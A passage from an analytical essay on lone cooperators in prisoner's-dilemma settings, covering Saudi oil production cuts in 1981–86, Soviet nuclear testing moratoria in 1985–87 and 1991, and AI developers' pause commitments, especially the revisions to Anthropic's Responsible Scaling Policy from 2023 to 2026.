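Most experiments of this kind cannot ruin a participant. In three of Weber and Murnighan's studies, every player received 60 units each round, so even a lone contributor earned 40. Players in the twenty-day experiment earned at least 1 point per round whatever their partners did. Players had no reserves to run down and could not profit by driving one another out. The results therefore help show whether others can be won over, but they probably overstate how long a firm or government would keep cooperating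 when its losses threaten its survival.

Most of the games are also short. The learning player in the earlier example gave up after nine failed rounds, and the games in Study 1 lasted only six. The confederates in Studies 3 and 4 were following instructions, so their persistence is not evidence of when a person facing the same cost would have stopped.

The twenty-day experiment suggests that some people stop cooperating only after long experience. More than 40% of its players looked like resilient cooperators at first, and Mao and colleagues point out that a one-day experiment would have overestimated their number. One player who cooperated at first wrote of being "cheated over and over again in the final rounds". After watching the daily bonus shrink, this player started defecting in round 10, later moved this to round 9 and finally to round 8. The player seems to have treated the accumulated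 losses as evidence of what the next partner was likely to do.

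## Saudi Arabia's oil production cuts, 1981 to 1985

Between 1981 and 1985 Saudi Arabia cut its oil output by about two-thirds to hold up the price. It was the swing producer in OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose thirteen members tried to keep prices high by limiting supply. A swing producer adjusts its output so that total supply matches what buyers want at the agreed price. If the price holds, all sellers gain, including those outside OPEC, but the swing producer gives up sales. It has to sell one barrel fewer for every extra barrel another member sells.

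### Falling output and income

OPEC doubled the real price of oil in 1979–80, and its customers responded by using less oil and buying more from other producers. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that demand for OPEC oil fell by nearly 40% between 1979 and 1982 and stayed low.

The output figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004). The prices are the average that American importers paid, adjusted for inflation, and come from Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*. Revenue and the change in official foreign assets come from the *Forty Eighth Annual Report* (2012) of the Saudi Arabian Monetary Agency, the central bank, and are converted at each year's average exchange rate.

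| Year | Saudi output (million barrels a day) | Price (1990 dollars a barrel) | Saudi oil export revenue ($ billion) | Change in official assets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 9.9 | 50 | 101 | +26 |
| 1981 | 9.8 | 49 | 111 | +42 |
| 1982 | 6.5 | 42 | 73 | +9 |
| 1983 | 5.1 | 35 | 45 | −7 |
| 1984 | 4.7 | 34 | 36 | −14 |
| 1985 | 3.4 | 31 | 26 | −6 |
| 1986 | 4.9 | 14 | 18 | −9 |

Saudi production fell to a low of 2.2 million barrels a day in August 1985, according to the CIA memo *The Saudi Oil Offensive* (1986). Estimates of the country's financial reserves vary. The CIA's *OPEC* (1985) put liquid foreign assets at $95 billion in June 1985, about a third below their peak three years before. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudi Arabia* (February 1986) reported a fall from $150 billion to about $90 billion over three years.

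### Who produced more

Saudi output fell by 6.4 million barrels a day between 1981 and 1985. OPEC's total fell by 6.3 million, according to the Energy Information Administration, so the other members together produced slightly more in 1985 than in 1981. Iran and Iraq, whose war had cut their output sharply by 1981, together raised it by 1.3 million, while the remaining members cut theirs by about a tenth. Several had made deep cuts before 1981. Gately calculates that between 1979 and 1985 every member reduced output by at least 20%, Kuwait by almost 60% and Libya by almost half. Other members therefore shared the early cuts, but Saudi Arabia bore nearly all of the later adjustment.

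OPEC introduced formal quotas in April 1982, and members other than Saudi Arabia persistently exceeded them. The CIA found that twelve of the thirteen members were producing at or above their quotas in the spring of 1985, and Nigeria at times exceeded its quota of 1.3 million barrels a day by more than 300,000. In April 1985 Iran's parliament reportedly ordered the national oil company to sell much more, and the country's oil minister authorised discounts. Saudi Arabia kept to official prices, based on $28 a barrel for its light crude. Weaker members discounted those prices to compete with producers outside OPEC, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis, tired of being fall guys, get serious about oil price war*.

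Producers outside OPEC had not promised to limit output. *A Study on the Role of Saudi Arabia as a Swing Producer* (Kang, 2012) reports that British and Norwegian output rose from 2.2 million barrels a day in 1980 to 3.5 million in 1985. Five developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt and India, doubled their combined output to 3 million between 1979 and 1985. OPEC's share of production outside the communist countries stayed above 60% throughout the 1970s but had fallen to 42% by 1985.

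### Warnings and the price collapse

Saudi Arabia had used threats before. In a comment published with Gately's paper, the economist M. A. Adelman recalls that Saudi Arabia broke up an OPEC meeting in January 1983. Within two months the other members had agreed to quotas, which they kept to for a time.

In June 1985 the oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, read OPEC ministers at Taif a message from King Fahd, who warned that Saudi Arabia would stop supporting the price if the others kept breaking the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Said to Have Exceeded OPEC Quota*, Fahd argued that if members felt free to act as they liked, all of them should enjoy that freedom. Yamani also threatened to cut prices and raise output. The other members still did not comply, and late that summer Saudi Arabia began selling oil under netback contracts.

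Under an ordinary contract, a refiner agrees a price for crude oil and loses money if petrol and heating oil then become cheaper. A netback contract sets the crude price later, as the sale value of the refined products minus the refiner's costs and a guaranteed margin. If the products from a barrel sell for $28 and the costs and margin come to $2, the producer gets $26. If the products sell for only $15, the producer gets $13 and the refiner still earns its margin. Refiners could therefore buy large quantities of Saudi oil without worrying that the extra supply would push prices down. Iran used netback contracts before Saudi Arabia did, according to MEES, an oil trade publication, which reported Iranian netback sales of 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day.

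Saudi output reached 4.7 million barrels a day by February 1986, more than double the August 1985 level. Crude prices fell by more than half in the first six months of 1986, to about $12 a barrel. In August 1986 OPEC agreed in Geneva to restrict output again, and a later agreement set a target of $18 a barrel. According to MERIP, a Middle East research organisation, Saudi Arabia insisted in return on a guaranteed quota of about a quarter of OPEC's output.

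Saudi Arabia's income from oil exports fell further under the new policy, from $26 billion in 1985 to $18 billion in 1986. But the CIA estimated that continuing as before, with output at the mid-1985 level, would have brought in only about $13 billion a year.

### What Griffin and Neilson found

Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, used game theory to compare Saudi Arabia's profits with what it could expect if cooperation broke down and each producer chose the output that was best for itself, given what the others produced (the Cournot outcome). They concluded that Saudi Arabia acted as swing producer from 1983 until its profits fell below the Cournot level in the summer of 1985, then abandoned the role and drove prices down to the Cournot level.

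Suppose, for example, that two producers have no costs and the price in dollars equals 48 minus their combined output. Their joint earnings are highest when they sell 24 units at $24, so each takes a quota of 12 and earns $288. Without cooperation, each would sell 16 units at $16 and earn $256. If one producer cheats and sells 13, the other, acting as swing producer, can keep the price at $24 by selling 11. It then earns $264, still more than $256. But if the cheater sells 14, the swing producer has to cut to 10 and earns only $240, so it does better to stop cooperating.

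Falling demand can have the same effect without any cheating. If buyers want 4 units fewer at every price and the other producer sticks to its quota of 12, the swing producer must cut to 8 to keep the price at $24. It earns 192, compared with about 215 if cooperation broke down.

Griffin and Neilson think Saudi Arabia adopted tit for tat after 1985 to punish excessive cheating. According to Fattouh's *Saudi Oil Policy* (2021), prices should be fairly stable while a swing producer absorbs the cheating, and more volatile when it matches the cheating barrel for barrel. Monthly Saudi prices did become more volatile after August 1985, but the new strategy was only partly successful. Griffin points out that a small producer may still gain by cheating if only one country punishes it. If the small producer seems determined to exceed its quota regardless, the others only hurt themselves by retaliating.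 Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates disregarded their quotas in the late 1980s.

### Why it stopped in 1985

Saudi Arabia abandoned its production cuts well before it ran out of money. In June 1985, the CIA put its assets at $95 billion and its deficit at about $20 billion a year at an output of 2 million barrels a day. At that rate, the assets would have lasted nearly five years. The CIA judged financial pressure to be far short of the level that would force a break with OPEC, but the kingdom broke with OPEC about two months later. A 1986 CIA memo was more pessimistic, warning that liquid reserves would have lasted only two more years without further drastic spending cuts. However, the largest withdrawal from official assets had been in 1984, and the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis to Use Reserves to Meet '87 Budget* (1987) still put reserves at $90 billion.

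Falling income could hurt the government even while it had reserves. It had begun cutting benefits for citizens, and many Saudi businessmen feared bankruptcy. The CIA concluded that the government preferred lower oil prices to the risk of growing discontent with austerity. An oil analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that the royal family had based its decision on the balance sheet. Shrinking reserves probably made the government less willing to wait, even though it could have afforded to.

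The shrinking market explains the timing better. With exports of about 9 million barrels a day in 1981, each extra dollar on the price earned Saudi Arabia about $3.3 billion a year. By mid-1985, the CIA's revenue estimate implied exports of only about 1.3 million barrels a day, so an extra dollar was worth less than $0.5 billion a year. Most of the benefit from a high price now went to other sellers. According to the memo, Saudi Arabia could produce more and earn at least as much as it did in mid-1985 at any price above $5 a barrel. Another round of cooperation was no longer worth its cost.

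Saudi Arabia also had little left to cut. The CIA estimated that the country would have no oil left to export if output fell to about 1.5 million barrels a day. It was therefore much closer to having no exports left to cut than to exhausting its financial reserves.

Saudi Arabia also could not expect the market to recover soon. Gately simulated what would happen if OPEC held the price at $26 or let it fall to $18 or $10. Demand for OPEC oil would return to 25 million barrels a day in 1997 at $26, in 1994 at $18 and in 1990 at $10, because lower prices would discourage rival producers and encourage consumption. At $18, Saudi Arabia and its close neighbours would sell enough extra oil to earn about as much in 1986 as at $26, and they would earn more over the next few years. Their total long-run wealth, including the value of oil left in the ground, was about the same in all three cases. The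 other members would lose revenue in 1986 at either lower price. Saudi Arabia therefore had a short-term reason to stop supporting the price, while the other members had reason to want it to continue.

Saudi Arabia's loss of hope that other members would comply also mattered, because their compliance might have made its burden bearable. In May 1985 Saudi output was 1.65 million barrels a day below its quota. The other members together produced about 0.95 million above theirs, so cheating accounts for more than half of the Saudi shortfall, and weak demand for the rest. If every member had kept to its quota, Saudi Arabia could have sold about 3.65 million barrels a day at the same total supply, close to the 3.5 million that the CIA thought it would accept. Three sets of quotas had failed to achieve this, and Iran had just stopped restraining its output. Saudi Arabia could reasonably have taken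 those failures as evidence that another appeal would fail too.

The fourth explanation is that Saudi Arabia meant to punish the others until they cooperated. Adelman sees the episode this way, as a game of chicken in which the largest member had to carry out its threats. The rise in Saudi output in the first months is not decisive evidence, since a government that only wanted more income would also have raised output. In February 1986 Saudi production was only a little above its old quota of 4.35 million barrels a day, which suggests that the country was reclaiming its share more than trying to do the greatest possible damage.

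Saudi behaviour in the summer of 1986 is stronger evidence of punishment. Gately calculated that at $12 a barrel the Saudis and their neighbours would have earned more that year by cutting output, even without help from other producers. Yet in July the Saudis were still refusing to be the only OPEC member to observe a quota, according to the Los Angeles Times. They were giving up income, perhaps to force the others to share the burden, though they also had an interest in keeping prices low long enough to win back customers.

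Kang argues that security was the main motive. Iran was attacking tankers carrying Saudi oil in 1984 and 1985, and Saudi Arabia needed money for weapons. The Saudi cuts were also helping Iran sell more oil and finance its war with Iraq. These concerns gave Saudi Arabia another reason to want more revenue and stop supporting the price, but the collapse in exports explains the date more precisely.

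The income Saudi Arabia had given up since 1981 was a sunk cost, but it could still affect the decision to end the cuts because it had reduced the country's financial reserves and brought so little cooperation in return. By the summer of 1985, exports were low enough to justify ending the cuts regardless of earlier losses.

### Was Saudi Arabia serving its own interest?

Some economists would object that Saudi Arabia was never a sole cooperator. Many studies treat it as a dominant firm that expects smaller producers to sell all they can, and restricts its own output because the higher price makes up for the lost sales. On this view, Saudi Arabia cuts output in its own interest, and the other producers' free ride is a by-product.

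Griffin and Neilson's result partly supports the objection. If Saudi profits stayed above the Cournot level until the summer of 1985, Saudi Arabia was better off supporting the price than it would have been if nobody had cooperated. It was therefore like a provider who benefits even when paying alone. It became a sole cooperator in the strict sense only when its profits fell below that level, and it stopped cooperating within months. The episode does not show a country accepting years of losses in the hope that its partners would start to cooperate.

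But the price Saudi Arabia defended was probably too high for a dominant firm concerned with long-run profit. Griffin estimated that a 1% price increase in 1985 would have reduced long-run demand for oil from the main Gulf producers and Libya by about 4.5%, compared with 2.5% in 1980. Given the 1985 estimate, the most profitable mark-up over cost would have been 22% of the price, while the actual mark-up was 78%. These estimates are rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a dominant firm that planned ahead would have let the price fall sooner. Fattouh also notes that the data have not supported the dominant-producer model well, and cites a 2005 study by Smith that found no clear pattern of Saudi Arabia acting as either a dominant firm or a swing producer.

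Saudi Arabia may simply have misjudged how long demand would stay weak. The CIA says it waited almost six years for a recovery that forecasters had long predicted. A country expecting a recovery could reasonably accept a few years of low sales, then give up when the recovery didn't come.

### The later voluntary cuts

Fattouh writes that the experience of 1985 still shapes Saudi policy, and that the country has since insisted that others share any cut. This was the main reason for creating OPEC+, the wider group that includes Russia. But Saudi Arabia has also made large cuts of its own on top of the shared ones.

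In January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Saudi Arabia promised to cut an extra 1 million barrels a day in February and March, while Russia and Kazakhstan raised their output slightly. It extended the cut through April and restored the output between May and July. In July 2023 it made another cut of the same size, lowering its output to about 9 million barrels a day. It announced this cut for one month, then kept extending it. From January 2024, seven other OPEC+ members, including Russia, made extra cuts alongside it.

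The eight countries began raising their output targets in April 2025 and had reversed these cuts by September, so the 2023 cut was no longer in force when 2026 began. They had agreed to hold output steady for the first three months of 2026.

Each of the later cuts reduced Saudi output by about a tenth, compared with two-thirds in the early 1980s. Saudi Arabia also set short periods after which it could reconsider, and it kept most of its exports, so it could still benefit from a higher price while it waited to see what other producers would do.

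## The Soviet Union's halts to nuclear testing, 1985 to 1987 and 1991

When the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985, it also committed itself for short, renewable periods. It set off no nuclear explosions for almost nineteen months, while the United States carried out 26 tests. Governments test to find out whether new warheads work and old ones remain reliable, so a country that stops alone may fall behind. Soviet leaders argued that both countries already had more than enough weapons and would be safer if neither improved them. If they were right, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, but the American government did not accept that description.

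### Four renewals

An American disarmament group proposed the halt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the group's deputy director complained that Moscow's first reply left it unclear whether the halt would depend on other countries stopping too. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, answered that question in a statement of 29 July 1985, which the diplomat Safronchuk (1985) passed on to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The Soviet Union would stop testing on its own until 1 January 1986, and would extend the halt if the United States stopped as well.

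| Date | Soviet decision | Reason or occasion | American tests since 6 August 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1985 | Halt from 6 August to 1 January 1986 | To set an example and prepare for a treaty | 0 |
| 15 January 1986 | Extend to 31 March | Plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | 9 |
| 13 March 1986 | No tests after 31 March until the next American one | Appeal from six governments, including India and Sweden | 9 |
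| 14 May 1986 | Extend to 6 August | Chernobyl nuclear accident | 13 |
| 18 August 1986 | Extend to 1 January 1987 | Foreign appeals and hope of a treaty that year | 18 |
| 18 December 1986 | Resume after the first American test of 1987 | Soviet security | 24 |
| 26 February 1987 | First Soviet test | The American test of 3 February | 26 |

The American totals come from the official list of tests held by OSTI, the US Energy Department's document archive, and include two joint tests with Britain. They match the numbers Soviet officials gave at the time. Press reports date the first American test of 1987 to 2 or 4 February, but the official list gives 3 February.

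Gorbachev repeatedly extended the halt even though his conditions for doing so had not been met. In a letter of 5 December 1985, published by the National Security Archive (1985), he told President Reagan that Soviet weapons programmes had practical needs, that the halt therefore had a fixed term, and that it would continue only if it was mutual. The United States did not join, but he extended the halt six weeks later. The condition he set in March 1986 failed on 10 April, when the United States tested again. The next day the Soviet government declared itself free of its commitment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Resume A-Tests in Wake of U.S. Blasts* reported. But it did not test, and Gorbachev renewed the halt after Chernobyl and again in August, twelve days after it had expired.

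### Why the United States kept testing

The Reagan administration held that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In a March 1986 letter to Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, Reagan wrote that limited testing kept American weapons safe, reliable and effective, and allowed the country to respond to the Soviet build-up (Reagan Library, 1986).

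The Reagan administration also distrusted moratoria. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. In a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House said the Soviet Union had ended that halt with about 40 explosions in a matter of weeks.

The administration's third reason was verification. The two countries had signed treaties in the 1970s that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified them. Reagan wanted better ways to check compliance before ratifying them, and he accused the Soviet Union of breaking its arms control obligations. He invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test. A complete ban remained a long-term goal, for a time when nuclear arms had been cut deeply, conventional forces were better balanced and deterrence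 mattered less.

Taken at face value, these reasons mean that the American government preferred both countries testing to neither testing, so its payoff for mutual cooperation (R) was lower than its payoff for mutual defection (P). Threatening to resume testing puts no pressure on such a rival, because it already prefers joint testing to a joint halt. Reagan did once suggest that only the timing was wrong. The Press' *Reagan not ready yet* (1985) reports that he said in August 1985 that a total ban would be fine once the United States had completed its own tests, though a spokesman insisted that policy had not changed.

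Congress was more open to persuasion. In February 1986 the House of Representatives called for ratification of the two treaties and new talks on a complete ban. The Soviet halt gave opponents of Reagan's policy a stronger case, but their opposition predated it, as the Senate had backed similar steps in 1984.

### What the halt cost

The Soviet Union probably gave up little at first by halting its tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quotes a British newsletter as reporting that NATO believed the Soviet Union had finished the tests it needed for two new long-range missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, before the halt began. It would have given up more as newer designs became ready for testing. The halt also covered explosions for civil engineering, which the Soviet Union had used widely.

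Soviet officials acknowledged some of this in public. American government analysts collected their remarks in an August 1986 report, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file on Gorbachev's speeches. Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's arms control spokesman, said that a country that goes on testing keeps gaining information while the other falls significantly behind. The commentator Alexander Bovin doubted that "our military comrades" were happy. Twice on television, Gorbachev mentioned letters from worried citizens. The day after he announced the August extension, party leaders summoned media officials and told them how to present it. The analysts took this as a sign that the decision was controversial at home.

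### What it gained

The halt's main benefit was political. Chervov said the political gains outweighed the military and economic damage, and the American analysts thought Gorbachev's leadership saw it the same way. If they were right, the Soviet Union was better off stopping its tests alone than if both countries had tested, at least in the summer of 1986. In that case, it was more like the provider who benefits even when contributing alone than a player that takes losses while waiting for its rival to cooperate.

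The halt also helped to bring foreign scientists to the Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Seismic stations detect the ground waves from underground explosions, so stations close to a test site could help show whether a country was keeping to a ban. The Soviet leadership formally backed the project on 9 July, according to George Washington University's *On building seismic stations* (1986). That day, scientists from three American universities set up the first station, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and all three Soviet stations were working by October.

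This weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, but not the argument that the United States needed to test. The American government gave the project little help. It would not let the Soviet scientists visit the planned station sites in the United States, because they did not represent their government. Soviet officials also limited access. Shortly before testing resumed, they told the Americans to switch off their instruments for at least three days, according to Papers Past's *Soviets to resume N-testing*.

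American policy moved a little, but this did not reduce the number of American tests. In July 1986 the two governments agreed to hold expert talks, without preconditions, on testing. In October, before meeting Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to ratify the two treaties and, once they were in force, to negotiate step-by-step limits on testing. The White House said in a statement that disagreement in Congress had threatened to make the country look divided (Reagan Library, 1986), which suggests the concession was aimed at Congress at least as much as at Gorbachev.

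### Why the halt ended in 1987

A secret memo of 8 December 1986 to the Communist Party's Central Committee, in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), argued for resuming tests because the United States had tested 23 times during the halt and further restraint might harm the Soviet Union's security and hurt it politically. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the armed forces were pressing Gorbachev to end the halt. But the draft resolution attached to the memo lists both the defence minister and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, among its supporters, so the military did not simply overrule the diplomats.

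Past restraint affected the decision because it had opened a gap between the two countries. The Soviet Union could not change the fact that it had missed tests, but the information the United States had gained from its own tests was a continuing advantage, and each new test could add to it. The memo does not discuss the chance that Reagan would change his mind. It was clearly written in the expectation that he would not, though with the aim of keeping up the pressure.

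They also believed that the Soviet Union could keep most of what it had gained. They proposed to hold the number of tests in 1987 to about the earlier level, to preserve the favourable impression abroad, and to offer to stop again whenever the United States did. Another six months of restraint would have increased the military disadvantage without improving the country's reputation much. This explains the timing better than a sudden loss of hope, because American policy had given little reason for hope from the start.

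The plan also avoided a repeat of 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with a burst of explosions. This time the government announced the resumption two months ahead and tied it to an American test. By mid-September 1987 the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That rate was somewhat faster than in the early 1980s but far slower than in 1961. In the same week the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing by December.

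### The second halt

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush called Gorbachev and told him the United States would withdraw many of its nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev called back on 5 October with matching Soviet cuts (History News Network, *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*, 2016). Gorbachev's measures also included a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Bush's had not.

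The Soviet Union gave up very little with this halt, because it had almost stopped testing already. The Nuclear Weapon Archive records no Soviet tests between November 1989 and October 1990, when the last one took place. A mass movement in Kazakhstan had campaigned against the Semipalatinsk test site since 1989, and the republic's president closed the site in August 1991. The Soviet Union was also short of money and close to breaking up. It would probably have tested little in the following year whatever the United States did.

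In April 1992 France suspended its tests until the end of the year and urged the other nuclear powers to do the same. The US Congress passed a nine-month halt that autumn. President Bush objected to it but signed the spending bill that contained it on 2 October, nine days after the last American test. The law allowed up to 15 more tests by September 1996 and banned them after that unless another country tested. Russia, which had taken over the Soviet arsenal, extended its halt to match. President Clinton renewed the American halt and in August 1995 backed a complete ban.

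### What had changed by 1992

The Soviet Union stopped testing for nineteen months in the 1980s while the United States continued. After the Soviet Union stopped again in 1991, the United States stopped within a year, in 1992. Soviet restraint alone cannot have produced the American halt, so something else must have changed.

The payoffs had changed most. Reagan had said that a test ban would have to wait for deep arms cuts, a better balance of conventional forces and less dependence on deterrence. By 1992 the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and both sides were cutting their arsenals. The United States had less need for new warheads, so it had less to gain from testing.

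Beliefs about whether weapons stay reliable without testing had changed less. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* (1995) still argued, much as Reagan had, that the country could not maintain its arsenal without tests, and called Clinton's decision unilateral disarmament. Bush's administration had also wanted to keep testing, but Congress overrode it with a spending bill, whereas in 1986 Reagan had satisfied Congress with an offer of talks.

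Reciprocity probably played a secondary role. Congress would have found it much harder to impose a halt while Russia was testing, and it wrote a reciprocal condition into the law. But the end of the Cold War would have reduced testing on both sides even if neither had announced a halt. Nobody can say how far testing would have fallen without the announcements, because they coincided with the end of the Cold War.

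### What a deadline can do

A fixed term limits how much a sole cooperator can lose before it reconsiders, and lets it stop without breaking a promise. It can also give the rival a reason to start cooperating. In the earlier example at δ = 0.95, the cooperator could commit for a set number of rounds, then either renew or defect for good. As with any announced deadline, a calculating rival waits until the last round of the term. It then compares the 60 it would get by converting with what it could expect from defecting once more in the hope of a renewal.

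If each term lasts one round, the rival should convert unless it thinks renewal is more than about 95% likely. That threshold falls to 77% with six-round terms and to 66% with twelve-round terms, because each renewal of a twelve-round term gives the rival eleven more rounds of free riding. Short terms therefore put more pressure on the rival than long or open-ended ones, and the cooperator loses less.

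The Soviet halt of 1985 shows how cooperating alone can fail. By August 1986 Gorbachev had renewed the halt each of the three times it reached its stated end, so American officials had good reason to expect another renewal. Even a firm deadline would not have moved the American government, because it preferred that both sides keep testing. A rival with that preference will stop only if it changes its view of the payoffs or loses control of the decision, as Bush did in 1992.

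The condition announced in December 1986 protected the Soviet Union better than the earlier end dates had. From 1 January 1987, it would refrain from testing only as long as the United States did, which turned out to be about a month. The American test of 3 February freed the Soviet Union to resume testing, and the United States conducted only one more test before the Soviet Union did so.

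## AI companies that paused or promised to pause, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 1986 the Soviet Union stopped extending its own halt and tied its restraint to what the United States did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, made a similar change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop developing more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, but it replaced that promise with others that mostly depend on what its competitors do. Later in 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice stopped some of its training without waiting for others to do the same.

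An AI developer that pauses loses time, and may lose revenue and fall behind its competitors. If the pause makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, including competitors that didn't pause. But a pause can also protect the developer from accidents with its own models, and if that benefit is large enough, the developer is not strictly a sole cooperator.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

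Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time in level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

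The company planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. The tests were meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company aimed to keep the danger point at six times the warning level, so a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the danger point.

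If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume training if the test proved too cautious. Otherwise it would have to wait until it had defined the next safety level and put the required security in place.

The promise had no time limit, and Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not count. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

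In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally. It hoped other leading developers would adopt the same standard. Each would then have to solve its safety problems before training a larger model, so competition would push them to make progress on safety.

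### The revisions

The changes below come from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards lag behind capability |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Same commitment, with more flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New and more detailed capability thresholds |
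| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that level 3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the unilateral promise |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
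| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

The unilateral promise lasted 29 months, but Anthropic had qualified it before then. Version 2.2 still required the company to pause training if a new model needed level 3 security that was not yet in place. But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The justification was that Anthropic's own models would add little to the total risk, a kind of reasoning the company had rejected in 2023.

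Other developers made promises with similar qualifications. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for adjustment if rivals do less.

Such clauses are a problem because every developer can use the same argument. Suppose four developers each create 1 unit of risk with strong safeguards and 5 without them. If the first drops its safeguards, total risk doubles from 4 to 8. If the others follow, the second raises the total by 50%, the third by about 33% and the fourth by 25%. Each can more easily call its contribution small than the one before, even though each adds the same 4 units and the total reaches 20.

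### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument for the change, given in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world might end up less safe.

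This argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A developer will keep its researchers, customers and influence through a two-week pause but may lose them during a two-year one. The argument also assumes that rivals would not slow down when a leading competitor does. If they are partly racing to keep up with that competitor, its pause could ease the pressure on them. Models of a lone slowdown differ on how much rivals would respond.

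In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. One was that its test results had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results were not very persuasive.

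Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Its third reason was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of protection against theft was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

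The first two reasons concern the chance that others would join in. Anthropic's example had some influence. Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But others had adopted only the less demanding parts of the policy, which gave little reason to expect that competitors would also accept a long pause.

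### What the promise had cost

Anthropic seems never to have had to pause under the policy. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others moved forward, had not yet arisen. It introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

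In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that level 3 security would require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. The company later described the overall cost of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable, and it kept them after dropping the promise.

Anthropic's promise therefore ended because the expected future losses from keeping it had grown, not because past losses had accumulated. The company had not spent months paused while its rivals advanced, and it had not run out of money. Suppose a company sees a 5% chance that its promise will force it to pause for four weeks. The expected delay is 0.2 weeks. If it later sees a 50% chance of having to pause for a year, the expected delay rises to 26 weeks, although it has not yet paused for a day. Anthropic resembles the player described earlier that stops when the next loss exceeds the expected gain, except that it gave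 up the promise before the large losses began.

The company's own account is not conclusive, because a developer that only wanted to keep up with its competitors would have reason to give the same explanation. But a company responding to commercial pressure would also have been concerned about the revenue and market position it might lose in a future pause, so under either explanation the decision depended on expected losses.

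### What replaced it

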